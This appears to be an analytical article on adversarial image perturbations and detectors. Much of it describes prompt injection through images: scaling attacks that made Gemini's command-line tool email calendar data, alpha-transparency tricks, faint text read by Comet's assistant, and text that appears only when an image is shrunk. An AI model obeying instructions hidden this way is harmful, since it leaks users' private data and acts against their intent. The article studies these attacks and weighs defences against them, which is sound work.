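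The theorem does not make detection impossible, and it has three main limits. The first is that its construction has to search too many images to be a usable classifier. A 224×224 colour image contains 150,528 numbers, and if each can change by up to 4 levels in either direction, there are as many as $9^{150{,}528}$ images to check. A search that skips some of them could miss the accepted image.

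Tramèr argues that the result still matters, because nobody knows how to make classifiers more robust through more computation alone. What's lacking seems to be data. On CIFAR-10, adversarial training can reach 100% accuracy under attack on the training images, but far less on new ones. His construction needs no extra data, so a detector that implied a much better classifier would be a surprising discovery even if the classifier were too slow to use. This argument is reasonable, but it rests on experience and, unlike the theorem, is not a proof.

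The result also assumes that attackers keep their changes within a fixed distance, using a measure of distance that obeys the triangle inequality. Researchers usually measure an adversarial patch by the number of adjoining pixels it covers. That measure doesn't obey the inequality, so the result doesn't apply to patches.

The theorem also does not rule out detectors that exploit knowledge of preprocessing, such as those for scaling attacks. Premise 2 covers every possible change up to size $\varepsilon$, while a scaling detector checks only for changes on the grid that the shrinking software reads. It provides no guarantee for other changes, so its existence does not imply a generally robust classifier. Finding the right label is also easier with scaling attacks, because a repair filter can usually restore the source image after a static attack.

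### Checking published claims

Tramèr used the theorem to check 14 published detectors. For each one, he calculated the claimed rate of handling images correctly, which means labelling the clean version correctly and either rejecting or correctly labelling every altered version. Where a paper gave only separate error rates, he subtracted them all from 100%. One CIFAR-10 detector from 2021 had a false alarm rate of 20%, a missed attack rate of 19% and an ordinary classification error of 5%, so its claimed rate was at least 56%. He then compared each detector's rate with the accuracy of the best classifier he knew of under changes half as large, which was 10% in this case.

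For 12 of the 14 detectors, the claim implied a classifier much better than any that existed. The table shows four of the detectors already described.

| Detector | Pictures | Claimed accuracy with detection | Best classifier, changes half as large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local intrinsic dimensionality | MNIST | at least 99% | 72% |
| Mahalanobis distance | CIFAR-10 | at least 81% | 59% |
| Feature squeezing | ImageNet | at least 67% | 54% |
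| Random-noise test | CIFAR-10 | at least 66% | 79% |

None of the papers claimed a breakthrough in classification, so Tramèr considered it more likely that their detection results were overstated. Most had tested only fixed attacks, but he treated their results as claims about every attack within the same limit. That is somewhat harsh on Xu and colleagues, who wrote that feature squeezing needed more testing against adaptive attackers.

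A detector can pass this check and still be useless. The random-noise test passed because its reported performance was below the limit implied by the best classifier, yet Tramèr and colleagues had reduced its hit rate to 0% a year earlier.

For systems with a mathematical guarantee, the option of rejecting images roughly doubled the size of the change they could withstand, which closely fits the theorem. On CIFAR-10, one such classifier had a guaranteed accuracy of 39% for changes of up to 4 levels, and a detector by another team had 37% for changes of up to 8. When both limits were doubled, to 8 and 16 levels, the classifier had 33% and the detector 32%.

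### Protective perturbations in artworks

Artists can use Glaze and NightShade to add protective perturbations to their pictures before posting them online. The perturbations are meant to interfere with AI models that train on the pictures. According to the University of Cambridge (2025), Glaze makes it harder for a model to extract an artist's style, while NightShade makes the model associate the style with unrelated concepts. In *Glaze* (2023), larger perturbations gave better protection, but artists also have to accept how the altered picture looks, so the researchers settled on a size that most artists were willing to tolerate.

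Detecting these perturbations helps anyone who wants to train a model on the pictures. *LightShed*, presented at the USENIX Security Symposium in 2025, describes a detector that caught 99.98% of pictures protected with NightShade and raised no false alarms. Its developers trained a network on protected pictures, and they could make as many as they needed because the protection tools are public.

LightShed also tries to undo the protection. According to *Interpreting Structured Perturbations in Image Protection Methods for Diffusion Models* (2025), it outputs a detection score, an estimate of the perturbation, and a cleaned picture, which it makes by subtracting the estimate from the image. The University of Cambridge reports that this effectively removed NightShade's protection.

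NightShade came out before LightShed, so the 99.98% hit rate does not show how well LightShed would detect a tool redesigned to evade it, and the history of trained detectors gives little reason for confidence. But results against a fixed tool matter more here than they do for attacks on a classifier, because an artist cannot update copies that other people have already downloaded, whereas an attacker can keep adjusting an image until it works.

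TU Darmstadt's *LightShed Presented at USENIX Security ’25* (2025) concludes that tools like NightShade offer "only a false sense of protection". The evidence supports this for existing NightShade images, provided that whoever collects them runs a detector.

### Detectors for vision-language models

An attack on a vision-language model can use the picture, the text or both. *Securing Multimodal AI through Internal Information Decomposition* (Yeon, Ha and colleagues, 2026) describes FlowGuard, which detects attempts to make such a model produce harmful answers. Some of these attempts use small perturbations, while others rely on wording or on text inside the picture.

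Like feature squeezing, FlowGuard compares a model's answers to different versions of the same input. It runs the model with the question alone, with the picture and a neutral request such as "Describe this image", and with the picture and question together. Each time, it records the probabilities of the possible first words of the answer, or more exactly the first tokens, which can be parts of words. From these it calculates four numbers. Two measure how far the combined answer departs from the text-only and picture-only answers, and one measures how well those two agree with each other. The remaining number, $S$, measures whether combining them makes the model more certain:

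$$S = \frac{H_{\text{text}} + H_{\text{picture}}}{2} - H_{\text{both}}$$

$H$ is the entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits. Suppose only two first words are possible. If the model is split 50–50 between them for the text alone and for the picture alone, each entropy is 1 bit. If the combined input gives a 90–10 split, the entropy falls to about 0.47 bits and $S$ is 0.53. A negative $S$ means the picture and question together left the model less certain. This can be a sign of an attack, but it can also happen with an ambiguous question.

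Yeon and colleagues trained FlowGuard on 10,000 ordinary pairs of pictures and questions, with no attacks, and it flags inputs whose four numbers look unusual. They report that it cut attack success rates from over 90% to under 15% and reduced the models' usefulness on harmless inputs by less than 3%. These figures are not hit rates or false alarm rates. They also cover many kinds of harmful requests, so they don't show how well FlowGuard detects small perturbations in particular.

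In another comparison, a detector trained on examples of one attack did very well on that attack but very poorly on others. FlowGuard's scores separated even unfamiliar attacks from harmless inputs fairly well, with an area under the ROC curve of about 0.88 or more. This supports training on clean data when the developer doesn't know which attacks to expect.

An attack can be new to a detector without being adaptive, meaning designed to evade that detector. The random-noise test failed in 2020 because attackers could keep its measurements within the normal range. An attacker who knew how FlowGuard works could try to do the same with its four numbers, and the drop to under 15% does not measure how hard that would be.

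## Hidden instructions in images read by AI models

Hiding instructions in an image is a form of *prompt injection*, in which an attacker puts commands into material that a user gives to a model, such as a web page or a photograph. A user might notice visible instructions before sending the image. But the model can receive a different version of the file from the one shown on the user's screen. If only the model's version contains the instructions, the user can't find them by inspecting the displayed image.

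| Where the attacker puts the text | What the person sees | What the model receives |
|---|---|---|
| In the pixels that shrinking software reads | The source image at full size | A shrunken picture with text in it |
| In the colours of partly transparent pixels | Those colours blended with the viewer's background | The stored colours, without the transparency |
| In a colour close to the background | Text too faint to notice easily | The same faint text |
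| In the broad light and dark areas of a busy texture | Foliage or cloth at full size | A much smaller copy in which letters stand out |

Faint text is the exception, since the person and the model can receive the same pixels. It works because the model detects letters that the person overlooks.

### Scaling attacks on deployed products

Trail of Bits' *Weaponizing image scaling against production AI systems* (2025) describes scaling attacks on AI products in public use. The security company's researchers succeeded against Google's Gemini through its command-line tool, website and programming interface. They also succeeded against Vertex AI Studio (Google's site for developers), Google Assistant on an Android phone, and Genspark, another company's AI assistant.

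In the most serious demonstration, a user gave the Gemini command-line tool an ordinary-looking picture. Shrinking the picture revealed an instruction for the model to email the user's Google Calendar data to an attacker. The tool showed no preview, so the user never saw the shrunken version. It also sent the data without asking, because the researchers had connected it to Zapier, a service that links applications, with a default configuration that approves every action. Vertex AI Studio displayed the full-size picture instead of the shrunken one, which falsely reassured the user.

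For systems that use bicubic scaling, the researchers hid text instructions in large dark areas of a picture. When the system shrinks the picture, the altered pixels turn those areas red while the letters stay black. A reviewer checking the picture at full size could brighten the dark areas, where slightly lighter pixels are easy to miss.

The demonstrations show that the attack worked on real products, but Trail of Bits gives no success rates and did not test whether people noticed anything or try the detectors built for scaling attacks. Those detectors should still apply if the output size is known, because the attacker alters a grid of pixels.

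The results also depend on the software of the time. El lado del mal's *Prompt Injection con Advesarial Preprocesing Attacks en Imágenes usando Anamorpher* (2026) identifies the model in the Vertex AI demonstration as Gemini 2.5. Neither Trail of Bits nor SecurityWeek's *AI Systems Vulnerable to Prompt Injection via Image Scaling Attack* includes a reply from Google or Genspark, so these sources don't show whether either company changed its products.

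### Transparent pixels

Some image formats, including PNG, store a fourth number for each pixel alongside red, green and blue. This *alpha* value sets how opaque the pixel is. Viewing software blends each pixel with whatever background it uses. For a stored value $T$, an opacity $\alpha$ between 0 and 1 and a background $B$, the displayed value is

$$V = \alpha T + (1-\alpha)B$$

Many AI systems discard the alpha values and keep the colours, $T$. An attacker can therefore store the target image in the colours and choose alpha values that make the blend look like the source image.

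Suppose one pixel has a stored value of 51 and an opacity of 37.5%, and its neighbour has a stored value of 0 and an opacity of 30%. On a white background both display as 178.5, so a person sees an even light grey. A model that ignores opacity receives 51 and 0, which are two clearly different shades. The trick depends on the background. The default photo viewer in Windows 10 uses a dark grey background with a value of 64, on which the two pixels display as about 59 and 45, and the hidden picture starts to show.

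*Transparency Attacks*, a paper from January 2024, reported successful attacks on GPT-4's vision model and several other systems. In a follow-up, *Exploiting Alpha Transparency In Language And Vision-Based AI Systems* (2024), people saw a stock chart that rose steeply while GPT-4 described a hidden chart that fell.

Xia and Chen (2025), in *AlphaDog*, tested the idea on a much larger scale, with 6,500 attack images and 100 image-recognition systems. Of these systems, 98 discarded the opacity data and two blended the picture with a solid background. The researchers made separate attack images for those two. They report a 100% success rate on systems that accepted the file format. The rate is so high because the system receives an undisguised picture of the target. In one example, ChatGPT read a speed-limit sign as 75 miles per hour when people saw 20. Written instructions would be as legible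 to the model as those digits were.

Twenty people recruited at a US university looked at attack images made for a white background. All named the source image correctly, and none reported anything odd. With so few people, the true share who would notice something odd could plausibly be as high as about 14%. Xia and Chen do not report a false alarm rate. The result also provides little evidence about viewers with a grey background.

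For grey backgrounds they rely on a calculation instead. The mean squared error between the intended picture and the displayed one stayed below 0.08, on a scale where pixel values run from 0 to 1. They treat this as confirmation that the attack stays hidden, but the limit allows changes that anyone could see. An error of 0.08 is an RMS change of about 72 levels out of 255, or a PSNR of 11 dB. The actual errors may have been much smaller, and some of the difference may be a uniform darkening that nobody would find suspicious.

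The detector relies on the fact that the target must be darker than the source at every pixel, because blending with white can only lighten a pixel. It discards the opacity to recover the target, then blends the file with each of the 256 possible grey backgrounds to recover what a person might see. It compares the target's histogram with that of each blend and flags the file if any pair overlaps by less than 5%. It made no mistakes on 1,000 attack images and 1,000 ordinary PNG files.

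An ordinary PNG file with no transparent pixels is an easy test, because all 256 blends are identical to the stored picture. Logos and signatures would be harder. If a black signature covers 3% of a canvas and the file also stores the transparent pixels around it as black, the stored picture is solid black, while the version on white is 97% white. The histograms overlap by 3%, so the detector flags a harmless file. The detector could also miss an attack that altered only a small grey area of a colour photograph, since the rest of the histogram would match.

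Xia and Chen argue that an attacker cannot evade the detector, because raising the overlap above 5% makes the target visible. Their example supports this for a picture hidden as a whole, since a dog's silhouette shows at 5% and the dog is clearly visible at 20%. They did not test an attacker who adapts to the detector.

The attack works only on grey pictures or grey areas, because a single opacity value cannot change a pixel's hue freely. Google, Amazon and Microsoft told the researchers that they were working on the problem. *Can You Trust What You See?* (2025) later extended the attack to video, with an example using Gemini 2.0 Flash. Developers can prevent the attack without a detector by blending each file with one fixed background, then both displaying the result and giving it to the model.

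### Faint text

Chaikin and Sahib, in *Unseeable prompt injections in screenshots*, hid instructions on a web page as faint light blue text on yellow. When a user took a screenshot with the assistant in Comet, a web browser made by Perplexity, and asked about it, the browser read the text and passed it to the model with the user's question. The model then used the browser's tools to follow the instructions. Chaikin and Sahib, who work for Brave, a rival browser maker, reported the problem to Perplexity on 1 October 2025 and published it three weeks later. Their account includes no reply from Perplexity and no test of how many people would have seen the text.

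Zhu (2025), in *Text Prompt Injection of Vision Language Models*, measured how faint the text can be. Zhu asked Llava-Next-72B, an open vision-language model, to choose the breed of the cat or dog in each of 500 photographs from four options. Software added a one-sentence instruction to give a particular wrong answer, changing each pixel value in the letters by no more than a fixed limit. The table compares the best results with those of ordinary adversarial perturbations, which Zhu computed on a related model or on the image-processing part that the two models share.

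| Largest change to a pixel value | Chosen wrong answer, faint text | Chosen wrong answer, adversarial perturbation |
|---|---|---|
| 8 levels | 37.6% | 7.8% |
| 16 levels | 65.4% | 11.8% |
| 32 levels | 76.6% | 12.6% |

Faint text was several times as effective as the perturbations at every limit and required far less computing. But it worked only on capable models, since smaller ones could read the text at full strength but didn't follow its instructions.

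Zhu says the text is hard to notice at 8 levels, but did not ask anyone to look for it. In Redgrave and Czajka's survey, participants flagged more than 80% of pictures altered by up to 8 levels, although those changes were spread over the whole picture. Zhu's text is easier to miss because it covers a small area, but the software places it where the colour is most even, and faint changes show best there. A reviewer can look for the text by multiplying the contrast of plain areas by ten, which turns a difference of 8 levels into 80.

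Software that scans images for text can defend against hidden instructions, but only if it reads text at least as well as the model does. DeepKeep (2026) reports that slanting or distorting the text was enough to defeat such scanners while models could still read it. It says the technique, which includes near-invisible white text on white, worked on GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 Mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.5, with varying success rates. The source is a press release, and DeepKeep sells AI security products, so this is weak evidence of how often newer models follow instructions in faint text.

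### Text that appears at small sizes

Zhao and colleagues made their textured images by guiding an image generator with a black-and-white picture of the words, so the letters became part of the scene's light and shade.

The researchers made 300 images from 30 instructions and ten kinds of scene. They showed each image to four commercial models, first at 512×512 pixels and then shrunk to 64×64, and asked what text the models could see. Another model, Gemini 3 Pro, compared each answer with the hidden instruction. An attack counted as successful if the tested model reported the instruction at the small size but not at the large one.

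| Model | Success at 64×64 | Success at 128×128 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 62.67% | 17.7% |
| GPT-4o | 60.33% | 15.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 57.67% | 30.7% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 54.33% | 7.0% |
| Average | 58.75% | 17.68% |

The average fell to 6.85% at 224×224 and to 5.60% at 336×336. An existing generator without the researchers' special training reached 41.08% at 64×64, which means much of the effect doesn't depend on that training.

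Few vision-language models shrink pictures to 64×64 pixels, a size that Zhao and colleagues call a stress test. Even OpenAI's low-detail setting for some models fits pictures into 512×512. The attack's lower success at larger sizes therefore suggests that it poses little threat to most current systems, but two features of the test weaken that conclusion.

The test counts an instruction as a failure if a model can read it at both 512×512 and 336×336, just as it does if the model can't read it at all. This suits the researchers' question about changes in meaning, but an attacker could also use text that the model reads at every size, as long as the user doesn't notice it. Every image also started at 512×512, so the final size and the scaling ratio changed together. The test therefore doesn't show what would happen to a 4096×4096 picture shrunk to 512×512, even though its ratio of 8 is the same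 as in the most successful case.

Zhao and colleagues measured only what models reported, and they state that they do not claim the text is invisible to people. People might read the text in full-size images better than the models do. Stepping back from a picture or squinting blurs its fine texture much as shrinking the image does, so a suspicious viewer may well be able to read the letters.

In a further test, AI agents usually did not obey the hidden instructions they read. The agents used web pages that contained one of the images, ordinary buttons and buttons controlled by the attacker. Gemini 3 Flash reported the hidden instruction in 67.67% of cases and GPT-4o in 30.33%, but they took a harmful action in only 4.00% and 3.67%. The baseline rates of harmful action were 2.33% and 1.67%. If each percentage comes from 300 cases, Gemini 3 Flash took 12 harmful actions compared with 7 at baseline,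 and GPT-4o took 11 compared with 5. These differences are small enough to be chance.

### Why common filters leave the text readable

Zhao and colleagues tried five filters on a separate set of 100 images, using a smaller Qwen model to read them. Without a filter, the attack succeeded 68% of the time.

| Filter | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 68% |
| Area scaling | 67% |
| Median of each 3×3 window | 67% |
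| JPEG compression, then area scaling | 69% |
| Slight blur | 67% |
| Covering random parts, majority of five attempts | 68% |

Area scaling and median repair work well against ordinary scaling attacks because those attacks rely on isolated pixels. Here the text consists of much larger shapes, since a stroke one pixel wide in the 64×64 copy is eight pixels wide in the original. A 3×3 median filter removes a lone dot completely but leaves the inside of such a stroke almost unchanged. The researchers' blur would reduce a lone dot to about 16% of its strength but leave the middle of the stroke at nearly full strength.

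Averaging actually helps the model to read the text. Suppose the letters are 20 levels darker than their surroundings on average, and the texture varies at random from pixel to pixel with a standard deviation of 40. At full size, the texture drowns out the letters. Area scaling from 512×512 to 64×64 averages blocks of 64 pixels, which gives

$$\text{texture} = \frac{40}{\sqrt{64}} = 5 \text{ levels}, \qquad \text{letters} = 20 \text{ levels}$$

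The letters are now four times as strong as the variation around them. The gain would be smaller in real foliage or cloth, where neighbouring pixels tend to be alike, but the letters would still stand out more than before. Averaging nearly erases the isolated dots of a scaling attack, however.

### How ScaleGuard detects the text

Filters can't remove the hidden text without damaging the picture, so ScaleGuard checks for text that appears only when the image is shrunk. A model transcribes any text in the full 512×512 image and in nine smaller copies, which cover three sizes (256, 128 and 64 pixels on a side) and three scaling methods (area, bicubic and Lanczos, which weighs a wider set of neighbouring pixels). ScaleGuard rejects the file if similar text appears in enough of the copies but not in the full image. Ordinary small print, by contrast, is readable at full size and disappears in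 the copies.

The researchers used 30 attack images and 30 matching clean ones to decide how many copies had to agree and how similar their text had to be. On another 70 of each, ScaleGuard rejected 28 attack images (40%) and no clean ones. It stopped 26 of the 43 attacks that worked without it, which lowered the attack success rate from 61.4% to 24.3%.

To imitate an adaptive attacker, Zhao and colleagues retrained the image generator for one round on eight images that had escaped ScaleGuard. ScaleGuard's hit rate fell to 27.5% (11 of 40), but the new images also worked less often, succeeding 42.5% of the time (17 of 40) without the detector. ScaleGuard stopped 11 of those 17, about the same proportion as before, so the lower hit rate is not clear evidence of evasion. An attacker would apparently have done better to keep the original images, although the two groups used different instructions.

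The success rates also depend heavily on how the answers are marked. The main results count a partly recovered instruction as a success. When Gemini marked the same test and required an exact match, the attack succeeded only 15.7% of the time without ScaleGuard and 5.7% with it. The adapted attack succeeded 17.5% of the time without ScaleGuard (seven successes) and 7.5% with it (three successes), which is too few to be sure that ScaleGuard helped.

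There were no false alarms on the 70 clean images in the first test or the 40 in the second, but these samples are too small to establish that the rate is low. The clean images were also matched to the attack images and may not resemble what people upload. A scanned form with small print could trigger a false alarm if a model guesses at words it can't read in the smaller copies, although ScaleGuard's requirement for agreement should limit this. Each upload requires ten readings by a model, and the researchers did not report how long that takes.

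### Showing users what the model receives

Trail of Bits advises developers to limit the size of uploads rather than shrink images. If a product has to transform an image, the company says it should always show the user the version that the model receives, including in command-line tools and programming interfaces. In a scaling attack, users would then be able to see the hidden text without searching the original image for faint dots.

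The preview has to show the exact image the model receives. If it is scaled by a different method, as an ordinary thumbnail might be, it can show the harmless source image while the model receives the hidden instruction. It would also fail to reveal a transparency-based attack like AlphaDog unless it discards or blends the opacity exactly as the model's software does.

Even an exact preview is of limited use against faint text, which is equally faint in both versions. The perturbations in *Chameleon* are tuned by software to a model's replies, so they might also influence the model without forming words a person can read. None of these papers tested whether users look at a preview or notice what is wrong with it. Someone who uploads one photograph might check the preview, but nobody is there to check when an agent opens hundreds of images on its own.

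Trail of Bits therefore considers limiting what a model can do after reading an image more important than a preview. It recommends that text in an image never trigger a sensitive action, such as sending private data, unless the user explicitly confirms it. In the calendar demonstration, a confirmation request could have alerted the user even though the picture looked normal.

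## What a detection rate is worth in use

Someone deciding what to do with a flagged image needs to know how likely the flag is to be right. That likelihood depends on the hit rate, the false alarm rate and the *prevalence*, which is the share of images that are altered. When altered images are rare, even a good detector can be wrong about most of the images it flags.

### From hit rate to the value of a flag

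Suppose a detector with hit rate $h$ and false alarm rate $f$ checks $N$ images, of which a share $\pi$ are altered. It flags $h\pi N$ altered images and $f(1-\pi)N$ clean ones. The share of flagged images that are truly altered, known as the *precision*, is therefore

$$\text{precision} = \frac{h\pi}{h\pi + f(1-\pi)}$$

The table gives two examples. The rates for warned viewers come from the quiz by Kelly and colleagues, and the rates for software are round numbers.

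| | Warned viewers | Software |
|---|---|---|
| Hit rate | 57.3% | 90% |
| False alarm rate | 37.1% | 1% |
| Prevalence | 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000 |
| Images checked | 10,000 | 100,000 |
| Altered images flagged | 57 of 100 | 90 of 100 |
| Clean images flagged | 3,673 of 9,900 | 999 of 99,900 |
| Precision | about 1.5% | about 8% |

Before the viewers look at an image, there is a 1% chance that it is altered. If they flag it, the chance rises to 1.5%, and if they don't, it falls to 0.7%, so their judgement is almost useless for picking out individual altered images.

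A flag from the software is much stronger evidence, which is easier to see with odds:

$$\text{odds after a flag} = \frac{\pi}{1-\pi} \times \frac{h}{f}$$

The ratio $h/f$ is about 1.5 for the viewers and 90 for the software. But before the software flags an image, the odds that it has been altered are only 1 to 999. A flag raises them to about 90 to 999, so about 11 in 12 flags are wrong.

Overlooking the effect of prevalence is called the *base-rate fallacy*, and security researchers have run into it. *Living-off-the-Land Abuse Detection Using Natural Language Processing and Supervised Learning* (2022) describes a detector for malicious computer commands that raised far more false alarms in use than its developers had expected, because malicious commands were so rare. In *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity*, Erbacher (2022) writes that most machine-learning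 detectors for computer intrusions still had false alarm rates of around 1 in 100, though rare exceptions reached 1 in 1,000. Lowering the software's false alarm rate to 1 in 1,000 would raise its precision from 8% to 47%.

Standard tests don't reveal this problem because they usually contain many altered images. *Securing Self-supervised Data Curation for Foundation Models Robustness* (2026), for example, uses 13,000 clean photographs and 13,000 altered ones. With equal numbers of each, the software in the table would have a precision of 98.9%. *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* (2020) recommends reporting precision, but warns that it can mislead if the test contains an unrealistic share of attacks. An operator should recalculate precision for the share of altered images expected in use.

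### How common altered images are

Nobody appears to have published a count of adversarially altered images in a real training set or among the pictures people upload. In a statement from TU Braunschweig (2020), Konrad Rieck, who helped develop the defences against scaling attacks, said that no cases had been reported. Apruzzese (2023) searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports about harm from AI systems, and found no real incidents caused by adversarial examples.

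More recent surveys have looked for instructions aimed at AI models in web pages. Khodayari, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, studied how common these instructions are, and Google searched the public web for known examples. According to Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild*, Google used a repository of 2 to 3 billion crawled pages per month. Because these surveys cover web pages, they don't show how common altered images are.

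The lack of reported cases is only weak evidence that attacks are rare. Victims may not notice a successful attack, and a system that prevents attacks without detecting them has no record of them.

Prevalence also depends on the attacker's goal. A single image can carry a hidden instruction, but planting a backdoor usually takes many. When Quiring and colleagues trained a network on small pictures, the backdoor worked 68% of the time with 1% of the training images altered and 97% of the time with 10% altered. A training set is therefore likely to contain either no images altered for this purpose or many.

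A whole training set is easier to judge than a single image. Suppose a set of 50,000 photographs contains 500 with a hidden black square. The peak-spectrum method, with a hit rate of about 81% and a false alarm rate of 1.07%, would flag about 405 of the altered images and 530 clean ones, so fewer than half of the flags would be right. But a clean set of the same size would produce only about 535 flags, give or take about 50 by chance, so a total of 935 would be a clear warning.

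The warning is reliable only if the operator knows the false alarm rate precisely. A clean set would also produce 935 flags if the true rate for that kind of photograph were 1.87%, so the operator would need to measure the rate on trusted images from a similar source.

A correctly flagged image isn't always an attack, either. Artists alter their own pictures to protect them from AI training, and *Interpreting Structured Perturbations in Image Protection Methods for Diffusion Models* reports that the LightShed detector flagged 93.8% of pictures protected with NightShade and 50.0% of those protected with Glaze. Other images have harmless edits. Fazlija and colleagues rejected one popular set of test photographs partly because some had watermarks and others might look modified to some people.

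### What a perfect score on clean images proves

If a detector's true false alarm rate is $p$, the chance that it flags none of $n$ independent clean images is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this chance to 5% gives the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with a perfect score, known as the 95% upper bound:

$$p_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

| Clean images tested, with no false alarms | 95% upper bound on the false alarm rate |
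|---|---|
| 40 | 7.2% |
| 70 | 4.2% |
| 292 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

Zhao and colleagues don't present ScaleGuard's perfect scores as a guarantee. The bounds for those scores are 4.2% in the test with 70 clean images and 7.2% in the test with 40. The results can't simply be combined into one test of 110 images, because the 40 images match instructions also used in the larger test and may be the same pictures.

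For the peak-distance method, tested on about 292 clean photographs, the upper bound on the false alarm rate is 1.0%. If 1 in 1,000 images is an attack, every flag would be correct at a false alarm rate of zero, but only about 9% would be correct at a rate of 1.0%, even if the method caught every attack. To show that the rate is below 0.1%, the researchers would have needed about 3,000 clean images without a false alarm.

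Even a large test may not help if its images differ from those the detector will be used on. The calculation also assumes that each image is a separate test, which isn't true of every detector. *SCR* (2026) describes a method that finds poisoned training images by first looking for suspicious classes, where a class is a group such as all the pictures labelled "cat". It caught at least 98% of poisoned images in every setting, with an average false alarm rate below 2%, and removed nothing from three unpoisoned training sets. This is encouraging, but because the method screens whole classes first, it had fewer separate chances to make a mistake than the number of images in those sets suggests.

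### Choosing a threshold

Loosening a detector's threshold catches more attacks but flags more clean images. The best setting depends on how much each kind of mistake costs. If a missed attack costs $C_M$ and discarding a clean image costs $C_D$, the average cost per image is

$$\pi(1-h)\,C_M + (1-\pi)f\,C_D$$

If loosening the threshold raises the hit rate by $\Delta h$ and the false alarm rate by $\Delta f$, it reduces the average cost when

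$$\frac{C_M}{C_D} > \frac{1-\pi}{\pi} \times \frac{\Delta f}{\Delta h}$$

Loosening the peak-spectrum threshold for the black square raised the hit rate from 80.7% to 85.4% and the false alarm rate from 1.07% to 1.85%. If 1 image in 1,000 is altered, the looser threshold is worthwhile only if a missed attack does more than about 170 times as much harm as discarding a clean image. If 1 in 100 is altered, the ratio drops to about 17. An operator who doesn't know the prevalence can repeat the calculation for several plausible values and see whether the decision changes.

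The 1% false alarm target that Quiring and colleagues used makes methods easier to compare, but it may not suit a particular system. Someone collecting millions of photographs for training can probably spare 1% of them, unless most of the discarded pictures show the same thing, such as striped cloth. A clinic that rejects a patient's scan may have to repeat it. If an AI agent has access to private email, a missed attack could do far more harm than a rejected picture.

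Discarding images also makes little sense if the detector is poor. Kelly and colleagues warn that people who learn of an attack might throw away good data. At the false alarm rate in their quiz, viewers would discard more than a third of the clean images.

If people review the flagged images, a false alarm takes some of their time, but the image is not lost. *Living-off-the-Land Abuse Detection Using Natural Language Processing and Supervised Learning* argues that accepting more false alarms is better in this case than missing attacks. This is true only if the reviewers can keep up. A service that receives a million clean images a day and flags 1% of them would need about 83 hours of review daily, even at 30 seconds per image. *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* therefore advises researchers to consider only false alarm rates that people could handle.

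### Prevention or detection

Prevention works even if nobody notices the attack. A system that shrinks images with area scaling, or repairs suspect pixels first, treats every file the same way, so it needs no threshold and doesn't depend on a person interpreting a flag correctly. In their 2020 work on prevention, Quiring and colleagues also objected that a system relying on detection alone must still deal with the images it rejects. A website can ask a user for another picture, but a robot that has to act on a camera image may not be able to get another.

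Prevention can also change the classifier's answer for clean images. In the 2020 tests, median repair changed the answer for roughly 0.4% to 1.1% of clean images, similar to the share that a detector with a 1% false alarm rate would reject. The faster random filter changed the answer for about 2% to 11%.

The main objection to prevention is that it doesn't reveal the attack, so the altered file stays in the collection and can still harm someone who downloads it and shrinks it with different software. The attacker can also keep trying without being identified.

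A detector can find such files and may help trace who sent them. Suppose an account uploads 20 images and a detector with a 1% false alarm rate flags five. If the images were clean and unrelated, the chance of five or more flags would be about 1 in 730,000. This is much stronger evidence than a single flag, but among a million accounts that each upload 20 clean images, one or two should still be expected to get five or more flags. Someone who uploads 20 photographs of the same striped curtain could get five flags much more easily, because the images are not independent.

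Quiring and colleagues (2023) give speed as another reason for detection, since checking an image once might be preferable to using a slower scaling method every time. This makes sense for a fixed collection of images that a developer uses repeatedly, but a service that receives new uploads would have to check each one.

The other reason is that a detector can protect a system that nobody can change. This is less persuasive, because an operator can also stop the attack before the image reaches such a system. Quiring and colleagues designed their repair filters to run before an existing scaling step. An operator who knows the output size could also shrink each image safely beforehand, so that the system has nothing left to shrink. A detector is more useful when the operator must pass on the original file unchanged.

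Quiring and colleagues recommend using both prevention and detection. Where an operator can prevent scaling attacks, it is better to do that first, because a detector may miss some. A missed attack then does much less harm to the operator's own model, so the operator can use a stricter threshold for flagging images to keep false alarms manageable.

### Having people review flagged images

Having a person check the images that software flags would be a poor use of their time if they saw only the full-size file. If viewers as accurate as those in Kelly and colleagues' quiz checked the 1,089 images flagged in the earlier example, they would confirm about 52 of the 90 altered images and wrongly confirm about 371 of the 999 clean ones. Precision would rise only from 8% to 12%, and the viewers would reject 38 altered images that the software had correctly flagged. The actual figures might be worse,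 because images that confuse software may also confuse people.

The reviewer needs to see whatever made the software suspicious, and the best view depends on the kind of alteration.

| Suspected alteration | What to show | What the reviewer might see |
|---|---|---|
| Whole-image scaling attack | The image shrunk exactly as the model's software shrinks it | A different picture |
| Local scaling attack | Enlarged views of the shrunken image and a shrunken copy of the repaired image | A small mark that appears in only one of them |
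| Scaling attack with an unknown shrinking method | The frequency spectrum, with the expected peaks marked | Bright spots at the marked positions |
| Faint text | Plain areas with the contrast raised | Letters |
| Adversarial example | The model's label for the image and for simplified copies | A label that doesn't fit the picture or changes between copies |

For whole-image attacks, the shrunken image should make the decision easy. If the file shows a sheep and the shrunken version shows a wolf, the reviewer doesn't have to look for faint dots. The shrunken image also helps the reviewer recognize false alarms. The photograph of a car with a regular radiator grille has natural peaks in its spectrum, but its shrunken version still shows the same car. A finely striped shirt is harder to judge, because shrinking can produce broad bands even when nobody has altered the image.

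The spectrum is harder to interpret. Quiring and colleagues give examples of attacks with hidden triggers, showing each attack image beside its shrunken version, its spectrum and the peaks their method detected. A reviewer could use the same layout, but would need some training to tell a suspicious peak from a natural one.

Reviewers cannot correct attacks that the software misses. In the software example, ten of the 100 altered images would never reach a reviewer. The defence for vision-language models described in *VALD* (2026) has a similar limitation. A quick check clears most clean images, and only the remaining images go through a slower process. The more images the quick check clears, the greater the risk that an altered one is among them.

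Evidence from phishing websites gives some idea of the workload. Apruzzese reports that in July 2022, one security company's detector was uncertain about 9,000 samples, or roughly 290 a day, which experts had to sort by hand.

Reviewers may also be unable to explain what they find. *Are Adversarial Phishing Webpages a Threat in Reality?* (2024) used 100 real phishing pages that had got past a commercial detector. Some had odd backgrounds or blurry logos, but the researchers could not verify that these features had deceived the detector. Similarly, someone reviewing an image may confirm that it contains odd noise without knowing whether the noise would affect a model or was meant to.

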